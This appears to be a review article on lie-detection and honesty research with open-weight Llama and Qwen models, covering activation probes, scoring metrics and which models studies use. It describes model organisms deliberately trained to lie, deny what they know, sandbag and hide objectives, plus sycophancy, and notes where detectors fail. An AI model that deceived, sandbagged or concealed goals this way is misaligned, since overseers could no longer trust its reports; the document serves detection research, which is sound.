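# Honesty research on open-weight Llama and Qwen models, and what it shows about closed AI systems

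## What open weights let a honesty researcher do

Honesty research on language models studies whether a model's statements match what the model itself treats as true, and how an observer could detect when they don't. It differs from accuracy research because a model can say something false that it treats as true. Much of the published work from outside the large AI companies uses models that anyone can download, frequently Llama, from the American company Meta, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most of the strongest models are closed, so outsiders can only send them text through an app or a programming interface (an API) and get text back. The findings therefore tend to come from downloadable models, while much of the worry concerns closed ones.

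### Weights and activations

A language model is a long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed unless the model is trained further. The "8B" in Llama 3 8B means that the model has eight billion of them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and the code to run the model. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reserves the term "open source" for models that also come with documented training data and a permissive licence. None of the eight model families it examined, which included early versions of Llama and Qwen, had openly available pretraining data.

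Activations are the intermediate results of a model's calculation, and they change with every input. The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for each token. *Truth is Universal* (2024), a paper on lie detection, writes each list as a vector **a** ∈ ℝ^d, where *d* is the number of neurons in the layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so it produces 36 of these vectors for each token.

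Researchers read the vectors because the vectors may contain information that the model's text leaves out. In the basic experiment, a researcher feeds the model true and false statements one at a time, saves each statement's vector at one layer, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the true statements from the false ones. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score **w**·**a** + *b*, where **a** is the saved vector and **w** has one learned number for each number in **a**, and classifies the statement as true if the score exceeds a threshold.

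### What a download adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access to an AI system into levels. With black-box access, a person can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole network, including its weights, activations and gradients (which measure how the output would change if a given number changed slightly), and allows fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the system itself, such as training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, an intermediate arrangement in which an outsider can run any analysis indirectly but cannot copy the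 weights.

Researchers who download Llama or Qwen get full white-box access but rather little outside-the-box access. If Llama repeats a falsehood, they can trace it through every layer, but they cannot look up how often it occurred in the training text.

A researcher's access to a model determines which lie detectors a study can include. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared four. One was a second language model that read the transcript, including any reasoning the first model had written out, and needed only text. Another used the first model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to a set of unrelated follow-up questions. The other two were probes, which needed the model's activations. If a closed model's interface returns only text, an outsider can run only the transcript reader, which loses its best evidence if the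 developer hides the written reasoning.

Reading activations can show that information is present in the network, but to test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change activations or weights and see whether the output changes. Miller and colleagues describe one team that edited individual layers and found that even minor changes in one specific layer could produce unaligned answers on subjects including biotechnology and finance. None of the closed interfaces in Miller and colleagues' survey allowed this kind of intervention.

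Fine-tuning lets a researcher create the behaviour they want to study. Nobody has a supply of deployed models with known secrets, so researchers train model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to show a behaviour such as lying about a hidden habit. Some closed developers sell limited fine-tuning as a service. As of June 2025, OpenAI's version accepted 512MB of data by default, offered three training methods with a few settings, and returned only summary figures on training loss and token accuracy. Customers could not see what had changed inside the model.

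Downloaded weights also don't change, so a lab that has saved them can rerun a five-year-old experiment on exactly the same model, provided it recorded which one it used. When a company retires an old version of a closed model, nobody outside the company can replicate the findings that depended on it. OpenAI also changed its fine-tuning service twice while Miller and colleagues were writing their report, once by halving the data limit. An open-weight model hosted by an outside company doesn't offer the same guarantee as saved weights, because the host controls what it serves.

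Closed models are still useful for honesty work. Prompting alone supports a great deal of research, including tests of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers don't have to run any hardware. Those studying frontier behaviour have little choice but to use closed models. But the range of uses is narrow. Miller and colleagues identified eight kinds of use, and all except prompting always or mostly required weights. They had to search separately to find papers that did anything other than prompting with a closed model.

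### False statements, lies, sycophancy and withheld knowledge

Suppose somebody asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". If it gives the same answer however anyone asks, it has the fact wrong but isn't being dishonest.

If the model instead answers "Canberra" to a neutral question and "Sydney" when instructed to mislead the user, the second answer is a lie as Cooney and colleagues define it: a false statement that the model believes to be false. Their trivia test works the same way. They kept only the questions a model got right under a neutral prompt, and took the right answer as evidence of what the model believed.

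In a third conversation, the user remarks, "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney," and the model agrees, though it would otherwise have answered correctly. This is sycophancy, which means agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy. It is also a lie if the model still represents Canberra as the answer while it agrees, but only a mistake if the user's remark changed what the model represents as true. The text is identical in both cases, which is one reason researchers want to look inside the model.

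A model can also withhold what it knows. Cooney and colleagues trained one to believe that its user was female and to keep quiet about it. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model chose the feminine forms. When the user asked directly whether it believed they were male or female, it replied that it had no information. That denial is also a lie, but a model can withhold knowledge without lying, for instance by changing the subject.

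All of these distinctions except the plain false statement depend on what a model believes, and whether language models have beliefs is still in dispute. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy, provisionally counts a model as believing something if it answers consistently across various related questions. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often, which gives the definition some support. However, a model told to play a role might adopt the false belief for the length of the conversation, and its false answer would then be sincere. Studies also differ on where a model must hold the contrary belief for a false statement to count as a lie. Cooney and colleagues require it in the same context as the false statement, and point out that some earlier work accepted it in any context. Under that looser definition, a detector can look bad because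 the model didn't hold the contrary belief when it made the statement.

### The Llama and Qwen families

Meta first released Llama in February 2023, and the versions from Llama 3 to 3.3 range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, according to the review *LLMs4All* (2025). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the 8B, 70B and 405B models in two versions each, a base version with no label and one labeled "Instruct". The base version has only been through pre-training, in which it learned to predict the next token on about 15 trillion tokens of text, and it continues whatever text it receives. The Instruct version has also been through post-training, in which Meta used several rounds of human feedback to make it follow instructions and behave as an assistant. The Llama 4 models of April 2025 use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Llama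 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters and Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion per token, according to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). (These "active parameters" are unrelated to the activations described above.) All the parameters still have to fit in memory, so the total determines whether a lab can load the model.

Alibaba's Qwen comes in more sizes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers six ordinary models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 235 billion, with between 28 and 94 layers. The later Qwen3.5 family runs from under 1 billion to 397 billion parameters, as *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers* reports, though Alibaba has kept some flagships closed. Qwen also comes in reasoning versions, which write out their working before they answer. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 are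 separate reasoning models, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the second has no switch to turn reasoning off. The original Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, using the same weights. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software switches reasoning off by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the model's reply, and that Alibaba has trained the model to answer directly after it.

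For honesty research, a model's version matters as much as its family. A base model that continues a false passage with another falsehood may just be predicting the text well, and it is unclear who would be lying. An instruction-tuned model speaks as an assistant, so its statements are easier to attribute to it. A reasoning model also produces written reasoning, which can reveal a belief that its answer then contradicts. Cooney and colleagues relied on this reasoning to check what their model organisms believed. Qwen3 can run with or without reasoning on the same weights, which allows an unusually clean comparison. Comparing a non-reasoning Llama with a reasoning Qwen also changes the training data, developer and architecture.

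The size of model a researcher can run depends mostly on hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140GB of memory. Most of the models Miller and colleagues looked at had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and they estimate that such models run on one graphics processor or a small cluster, depending on how much the researcher compresses them.

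### Scoring a lie detector

A detector scores each answer, and the researcher picks a threshold above which an answer is labeled a lie. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged as a lie | Passed as honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The true positive rate is the share of lies the detector catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest answers it wrongly flags, here 20 out of 400, or 5%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Here it is (80% + 95%) / 2 = 87.5%, which papers usually write as 0.875. Ordinary accuracy would be 92%, but a detector that never flagged anything would still score 80% because 400 of the 500 answers are honest, while its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

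A false positive rate of 5% is often too high when lies are rare. In a set of 10,000 answers containing ten lies, a detector with that rate that catches eight of the lies also flags about 500 honest answers. Many papers therefore report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate of 1%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing also gives an AUROC of 0.5.

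AUROC and balanced accuracy can differ widely for the same detector. With the threshold at 0.95 in that example, the detector flags nothing, so balanced accuracy drops to 0.5 while AUROC stays at 0.83. Cooney and colleagues found a similar gap with one of the probes they tested. They set its threshold to flag 1% of a set of ordinary answers, then ran it on models they had trained to lie, and got an AUROC of 0.75 with a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. The probe still scored lies above honest answers more often than not, but at that threshold it classified them little better than chance. Anyone comparing two papers should check that they report the same measure before concluding that one method beats the other.

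### Fitted probe, recipe and conclusion

When a paper reports that a lie detector "works on Llama", three different things might carry over to another model.

The fitted probe, meaning the particular numbers in **w** and *b*, normally belongs to one layer of one model. The sum can't be computed for another model whose vectors have a different length. Even when the lengths match, the result means very little, because there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to store the same information in the same position. The main exception is a fine-tuned copy of the original model, since it starts from the same weights, but Cooney and colleagues still chose to train a new probe for every copy.

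A probe's recipe is the procedure that produced it: the set of statements, the way of choosing a layer, the type of classifier, and the rule for setting the threshold. Anyone with a model's weights can rerun the recipe on that model. Cooney and colleagues ran theirs on 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. A rerun on a different model is seldom an exact copy, because a filter that keeps only the questions a model can answer will keep different questions for different models. On a closed model, only the developer can run a recipe that needs the model's activations.

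The conclusion is the general claim that readers take away, for instance that models carry an internal signal of their own lying and that a probe can read it. Successfully rerunning a recipe on another model doesn't guarantee that the conclusion holds there. Across those 31 models, detectors did better on the more capable ones when the lies came from instructions in the prompt, which looks encouraging for frontier systems. The same recipes ran without difficulty on models that had learned to lie through fine-tuning, but even the probe that held up best fell from a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.65, so the encouraging result did not extend to that kind of lie. This drop may not generalize either, since all the models fine-tuned to lie came from two closely related Qwen models.

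We shouldn't expect a probe fitted to Llama to run on a closed frontier system. The following sections cover which methods still work on a different model, and what it takes to argue that a conclusion holds beyond the models studied.

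## How far honesty research depends on Llama and Qwen

Honesty researchers outside the large companies need downloadable weights for most of their work. It is less clear whether they need Llama and Qwen in particular, because the available counts show roughly how popular each model family is in AI research in general. Evidence on honesty research has to come from the papers in that field.

### What researchers do with downloaded weights

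Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight open model families in the title or abstract. They kept the 258 that needed the weights (242 without duplicates) and sorted them into categories that could overlap. Of these papers, 67% fine-tuned a model and 27% examined its internals, the two uses that matter most for honesty research. The other categories were compressing models to run on less hardware (27%), modifying them in some other way (16%), continuing their pretraining on new text (8%), combining them (8%), and benchmarking hardware (three papers).

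Of about 200 reviewed papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3, 129 used the models, and all 129 prompted them. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model, in each case one from OpenAI's GPT-3 series.

The comparison is slightly uneven because Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open model. Their study therefore doesn't show how often researchers with access to a model's weights use them.

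The sample also can't show which family is more popular, because Miller and colleagues read at most 100 papers for each and included two Qwen generations that had each missed one of their selection thresholds. Their raw search results are a better measure of popularity. Between September 2024 and January 2025, they found 522 papers with at least two citations that named Llama 2, 226 that named Llama 3, and only 46 for the two Qwen generations together. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1,163. The citation requirement favours older models, but Llama was well ahead of Qwen at that point.

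### Mentions and downloads

Two counts from August 2026, both generated automatically by Keenable's software, conflict on whether Qwen has overtaken Llama in research. *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of every submission in four subject categories on arXiv, the preprint server. *Qwen overtook Llama in the 2026 research sample* (2026) used a much smaller set of papers from targeted web searches.

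| | Full count | Search sample |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 277,735 submissions since December 2022 | 88 papers from 1,499 search results |
| Percentages are shares of | all papers in the quarter | all model mentions in the year |
| Latest period | third quarter of 2026, to 24 August | 2026, to 24 August |
| Llama | 1.92% | 17.9% (12 of 67) |
| Qwen | 1.30% | 29.9% (20 of 67) |

One set of percentages is so much larger because the denominators differ, but the order flips because of the sampling. The search sample depended on which model families somebody searched for, and Keenable warns that it may over-represent recent work on Qwen. It contained no Qwen papers for 2024, although the full count already had Qwen in 0.10% of papers in the first quarter of that year. Qwen's lead in the sample is also only eight mentions out of 67, or 12 percentage points. Even if the mentions were a random draw,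 the 95% margin of error on that gap would be about 16 points.

The full count therefore better shows which family authors name more often. In that count, Llama fell from a peak of 2.66% in late 2024, while Qwen rose to 1.52% in the second quarter of 2026 and then fell slightly. Gemma, Google's open family, had reached 0.88% by the third quarter.

Abstracts don't reliably show which models a paper used, though. Cooney and colleagues built all their model organisms on Qwen, yet their abstract names neither Qwen nor Llama, so a search like Keenable's would miss the paper. An abstract may also mention Llama only for comparison. Keenable states that it does not review or verify these automatic reports. Neither count separates honesty research from other research.

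WIRED analyzed more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a major AI conference. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), the analysis found that Llama was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions and that more than 60 papers by US authors used Qwen. These figures show that researchers in each country use the other's models, but they can't be used to rank the two families either, because they leave out Chinese papers on Qwen and American papers on Llama.

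Downloads favour Qwen much more strongly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Qwen overtook Llama in cumulative downloads in September 2025 and had 942 million by March 2026, against Llama's 476 million. Qwen also leads in new derivatives, meaning fine-tuned copies and other adaptations that people upload. Its share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%.

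Counts of downloads and derivatives are weaker evidence about research than counts of papers. A lab that downloads a model once and studies it for two years may add one download, while automated software can add thousands. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's download history, gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests keep downloading a small model that hardly anyone uses. Derivatives are a bit closer to honesty research, since every model organism is a derivative, but most people who upload them have other purposes.

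The totals also don't show large differences by size. Very small models get many downloads, and Qwen has a lot of them. In Lambert and Brand's May 2026 figures for models with 50 to 100 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 70B came first with 21.6 million downloads, and Llama 3.3 70B had 11.9 million. Qwen2.5 72B, the nearest Qwen in size, had 6.7 million. Llama 3.1 8B also led its size class, with 152 million downloads against 134 million for Qwen2.5 7B. A researcher who wants a 70B model could therefore still reasonably see Llama as the default.

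### A sample of honesty papers

Cooney and colleagues catalogued the model organisms in recent lie-detection and auditing research. They found seven open-weight families, and every one includes at least one version built on a Llama model. Five include Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen, Gemma and Mistral each appear in three families.

The sample below starts with the papers behind that catalogue and adds Cooney and colleagues' own study, three other 2026 papers on lies or withheld knowledge, and earlier detection studies whose models are named in the 2026 papers. This selection includes no sycophancy studies and nothing from 2023, so the tally covers only research on lie detection and hidden knowledge from 2024 onwards.

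Several of these papers train models to hide something. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) made models perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in two papers including *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, gave models secrets to keep, such as a word or the user's gender. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models to underperform on purpose. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), contains models with 14 different hidden behaviours. Marks and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) made an open version in *Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

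Other researchers focus on detection. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe that later papers often use as a baseline. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) assembled *Liars' Bench*, a collection of honest and lying transcripts. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on Claude models in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models*. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), Boxo and colleagues (2025) compared probes on Qwen models of different sizes.

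The three additions from 2026 are *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, on attempts to extract what censored models know; *The Geometry of Lies*, on internal directions associated with lying; and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, which includes a case study on lie detection.

| Study | Subject | Models studied |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) | Hidden abilities | Llama, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B |
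| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) | Deception probe | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Boxo and colleagues (2025) | Probes by model size | Qwen, 1.5B to 14B |
| Cywiński and colleagues (2025), two papers | Secret knowledge | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) | Lie-detection benchmark | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 3 27B |
| Taylor and colleagues (2025) | Deliberate underperformance | Llama 3.3 70B |
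| Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) | Hidden objective | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Marks and colleagues (2025) | Hidden objective | Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | Lie detection | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 3.7 (closed) |
| Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) | Hidden behaviours | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B |
| *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* | Withheld knowledge | Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 VL 8B |
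| *The Geometry of Lies* | Lie detection | Llama, Gemma, Qwen |
| *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* | Lie detection | Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen |
| Cooney and colleagues (2026) | Lie detection | 32 models from nine families |

Twelve of the 14 rows use open-weight models, and all twelve include Llama or Qwen. Llama appears in ten, Qwen in seven, Gemma in five, Mistral in three and DeepSeek in two. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and the Chinese families GLM, Kimi, MiniMax and MiMo appear only in Cooney and colleagues' study.

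The claim that this corner of the field relies on Llama and Qwen holds up fairly well, though it relies more on Llama than on Qwen. Half of the twelve rows also include at least one other open family. In Cooney and colleagues' results on prompted lies, 11 of the 32 models are Qwen, seven are Gemma, and only one is Llama.

Qwen is also a fairly recent addition. It appears in two of the seven open-weight rows from 2024 and 2025, and in all five from 2026. Llama appears in six of the seven and four of the five. These numbers are tiny, but as in Keenable's full count, researchers seem to have added Qwen without dropping Llama.

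The studies in the table did not all choose their models independently, either. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* takes its transcripts from *Liars' Bench*, so it uses the models that Kretschmar and colleagues chose for that benchmark. Cooney and colleagues adapted hidden behaviours from *AuditBench* and from Cywiński and colleagues. A few early choices of model can therefore account for a good part of the tally.

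### Why researchers choose these models

Limited GPU memory rules out many models before researchers consider scientific reasons for choosing one. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024), a benchmark of methods for catching unsafe output, required open models to fit in standard GPU memory so that ordinary research groups could run them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting rather than honesty, ran 12 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, each with at most 9 billion parameters, on a single 48GB GPU.

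The weights of an 8B model take 16GB and fit easily on that card. A 27B model needs 54GB, which requires a bigger card or a second one. The weights of a 70B model alone nearly fill three such cards. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two would shrink them to 35GB, but it would alter the activations, and a probe fitted to the compressed model might not work on the original.

Model families with many sizes let researchers study the effect of scale. If a probe works on a large Qwen and fails on a small Gemma, the cause could be size or another difference between the models. Comparing sizes within one family removes many, though not all, of those other differences. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, lists eight Qwen1.5 chat models from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, but only three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3. Boxo and colleagues used Qwen's closely spaced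 sizes to find that probes were near chance at 1.5B and much better from 7B to 14B. A similar experiment on the main Llama 3 models would have a large gap between 8B and 70B. Researchers can also use a weak and a strong model from one family in the same experiment. Taylor and colleagues, for example, trained Llama 3.3 70B to imitate Llama 3.1 8B.

Licences matter more to teams that train model organisms than to teams that only read activations. Reading activations requires permission to run the model. Teams that train a model organism usually want to publish it, as Cooney and colleagues did, so they also need permission to share a modified copy. Lambert and Brand attribute much of Llama 3's adoption to its permissive licence and range of sizes.

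When a software library already supports a model, researchers don't have to write their own code to find and save the right activations. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, for example, downloaded all its models from Hugging Face and ran them in TransformerLens, a library for studying what happens inside language models. This existing support favours popular model families, and each new study that uses them gives the library's maintainers another reason to keep supporting them.

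Once researchers have settled on a model, they probably keep using it mainly because they can compare their results with earlier ones. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* is about Qwen3, but its appendix begins with Llama 3.3 70B. The team rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, a logistic regression on activations after layer 22, and ran it on the same role-playing dataset. They could then check their result against the published one to confirm that their code worked before using it on Qwen. For the new models, they searched for suitable settings and chose layer 47 for Qwen3 32B and layer 20 for Qwen3 VL 8B.

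Shared datasets also limit which models researchers can use. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* set out to test whether a probe trained on one kind of lie would catch three other kinds from *Liars' Bench*. In two of them, pressure to avoid causing harm leads the model to answer falsely. In the third, called the convincing game, the model claims the opposite of its established description of itself. The full comparison was possible only on Llama, which had data for all three. Gemma had data only for the convincing game, and Mistral and Qwen had data only for the two harm-pressure settings.

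Using the same model is not enough to make two results comparable, so anyone who repeats a probe test on Llama also has to match the text format. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-tested eight earlier probes, including one originally trained on bare factual statements without the formatting that marks turns in a chat. That probe could struggle in chats, so the study added a version adapted to them.

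### Llama 3.3 70B and the move to Qwen 3.5 and 3.6

By 2025 Llama 3.3 70B had become the usual large model for honesty research. It was big enough to lie fluently when asked, and a university group could run it on a few graphics cards. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe gave later teams a baseline on it. Outsiders could not download the model organism that Marks and colleagues built on a closed Claude model, but Sheshadri and colleagues' replication put a similar hidden objective into Llama 3.3 70B. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models, *Liars' Bench* and *AuditBench* later used the same model, so anyone starting a new study could reuse transcripts, model organisms and published scores.

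Cooney and colleagues argue that Llama 3.3 70B is now a poor choice for studying trained lies. A follow-up question such as "did you lie?" is informative only if the model can report on itself with some accuracy, and they found that Llama 3.3 70B often can't. When they asked the ordinary version 22 yes/no questions about its objectives and training, it gave four false confessions, such as agreeing that it had a hidden objective. On 11 questions about deliberate underperformance, it gave three, and Llama 3.1 8B gave six.

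A direct comparison of Llama 3.3 70B with Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B used 40 questions about each of four *AuditBench* behaviours that none of the models had learned. Llama falsely confessed to the behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, and the Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A confession from a fine-tuned copy of Llama is therefore hard to interpret, because the original model might have confessed too.

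Part of the problem is that Llama 3.3 70B is old. Cooney and colleagues list its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several capability tests, as 14, compared with 42 for Qwen 3.5 27B and 46 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The two Qwen models also need less than half as much memory as Llama 3.3 70B.

Qwen is not the only alternative to Llama. Gemma 3 27B and both gpt-oss models gave no false confessions on the 11 questions about underperformance, so that test counts against the two Llamas but doesn't favour Qwen over the others. Qwen's main advantage for Cooney and colleagues was its written reasoning. The gpt-oss models also reason, but nobody can switch their reasoning off, so Cooney and colleagues could not train one of their four detectors on them.

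So far, the move to Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 is mostly limited to this study, although *AuditBench* and the work on censored models had already added Qwen3. A team that follows it has to retrain the older detectors on Qwen and make new model organisms if the existing ones don't suit its question. Cooney and colleagues kept Llama 3.3 70B in their tests of prompted lies, which allows at least one direct comparison with the earlier work.

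## Training a truth or lie probe on an open model

Training a new probe for each model takes little computing power. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler recorded Llama 3 8B's activations for about 45,000 statements in less than two hours on one 48GB graphics card. Choosing training text that isolates truth or lying is much harder, and so is finding out what the finished probe responds to.

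### The procedure

Training starts with labeled text. A truth probe uses statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", each labeled true or false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) built its main datasets from simple, unambiguous statements about facts its models had very likely learned, because a probe can't find knowledge that a model doesn't have. A lie probe uses replies from conversations, each labeled honest or dishonest. The model can write these replies itself (on-policy), or the researcher can prefill them by inserting text as though the model had written it. Prefilling gives the researcher control over the wording, but the model might never have produced that reply on its own.

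Next, the researcher runs the text through the model and saves a vector at a chosen layer and token. Marks and Tegmark used a technique called patching to guide this choice. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and had it continue with "TRUE" or "FALSE". They reran the prompt many times, each time replacing a single vector with the matching one from a prompt about Toronto, and recorded how far the swap pushed the model towards "TRUE". Some of the influential vectors were at the end of the statement and its full stop, after the whole claim but before the answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the full stop's vector, at layer 15. When they used the last word's vector instead, statements ending in the same word, such as "China", sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true.

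Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 of Llama 3 8B because true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to the spread within each group. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski and colleagues (2026), used the earliest layer that gave the best AUROC on held-out training data. For most probes this was a middle layer, but for two it was layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B. Those two probes worked badly there on most of the later tests, so von Klinski and colleagues chose different layers for them using a separate role-play dataset.

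A reply contains many tokens, so a lie probe also needs a rule for producing one score per reply. Some probes average over the tokens, while others use a single token, such as the marker that ends the model's turn.

The researcher sets the probe's threshold by scoring honest replies. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of those replies exceed.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on data from a different source. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, show why testing on a held-out part of the training data isn't enough. For each of ten sets of honest and deceptive replies from Gemma 2 9B, they trained a probe on 80% of the set and tested it on the remaining 20%. AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten sets. A probe trained on unrelated text averaged 0.689 across the same ten sets.

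### Fitting the direction

The simplest way to fit a direction is to subtract one average from another:

**θ** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋

Here **μ**₊ is the average vector of the true statements and **μ**₋ the average vector of the false ones. The score of a new statement is **θ**·**a**. If the researcher centres the data so that the midpoint between the two averages is zero, a positive score means "true".

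Logistic regression finds a direction by trial and improvement. It converts the linear score into a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**a** + *b*))

Training adjusts **w** and *b* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty for large numbers in **w**.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the researcher has saved their activations for two true and two false statements. Changing a statement from false to true adds 4 to the first neuron's activation. Some of the statements are about places, which adds 2 to both neurons' activations whether or not the statement is true.

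| Statement | Vector | Difference-of-means score | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a place | (3, 1) | 12 | 2 |
| True, not about a place | (1, −1) | 4 | 2 |
| False, about a place | (−1, 1) | −4 | −2 |
| False, not about a place | (−3, −1) | −12 | −2 |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so **θ** = (4, 0), which points in the direction that truth moves the vectors, and each score is four times the first number. Logistic regression with little or no penalty approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, which here is (1, −1). Subtracting the second number cancels the effect of places, so with **w** = (1, −1) and *b* = 0, each true statement scores 2, a probability of 0.88, and each false one scores −2, a probability of 0.12.

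That helps as long as the second number follows the same pattern as in training. If the effect of places triples, the false statement about a place moves to (3, 5). The difference-of-means probe then labels it true, while the logistic probe still labels all four statements correctly. If a new text format instead adds 3 to every statement's second number, the logistic scores drop to −1 for the true statements and −5 for the false ones. The logistic probe then labels everything false, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, but its AUROC is still 1 because it ranks the true statements above the false ones. The difference-of-means scores don't change.

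Marks and Tegmark offer a correction for new data that resemble the training data. It replaces **θ** with **Σ**⁻¹**θ**, where **Σ** describes how the activations vary together within each group, and this tilts the direction much as logistic regression does. In their experiments, difference-of-means probes classified statements about as well as logistic regression did, and changing activations along the difference-of-means direction had more effect on the model's output. This gives researchers who want to intervene on the model a reason to prefer difference-of-means probes. For detection alone, the choice of training data matters more than the choice between these two methods.

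### Truth probes from 2022 to 2024

The first of the well-known truth probes needed no labels. Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), answered each question with both "Yes" and "No" and saved a vector for each version. Their method, contrast-consistent search, fits a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and minimizes

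(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second prevents the probe from giving every answer 0.5. The weakness is that opposite answers can differ in other consistent ways. The method removes the most obvious difference, between the "Yes" and "No" wording, but as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, the strongest difference that remains may not be knowledge.

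In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network, instead of a linear probe, on labeled true and false statements about various topics. It classified such statements accurately, but Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it failed when they inserted the word "not".

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li and colleagues used a truth direction to change what LLaMA and two fine-tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna, wrote. They used labeled questions and answers to find the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most related to truthful answers, then shifted those heads' activations along the truth direction while the model was writing. Zou and colleagues made honesty their main worked example in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They compared a model's activations on the same true statement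 after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be untruthful, and used the main direction of difference between these pairs as their probe. The probe's labels therefore come from the instruction, not from whether the statement is true.

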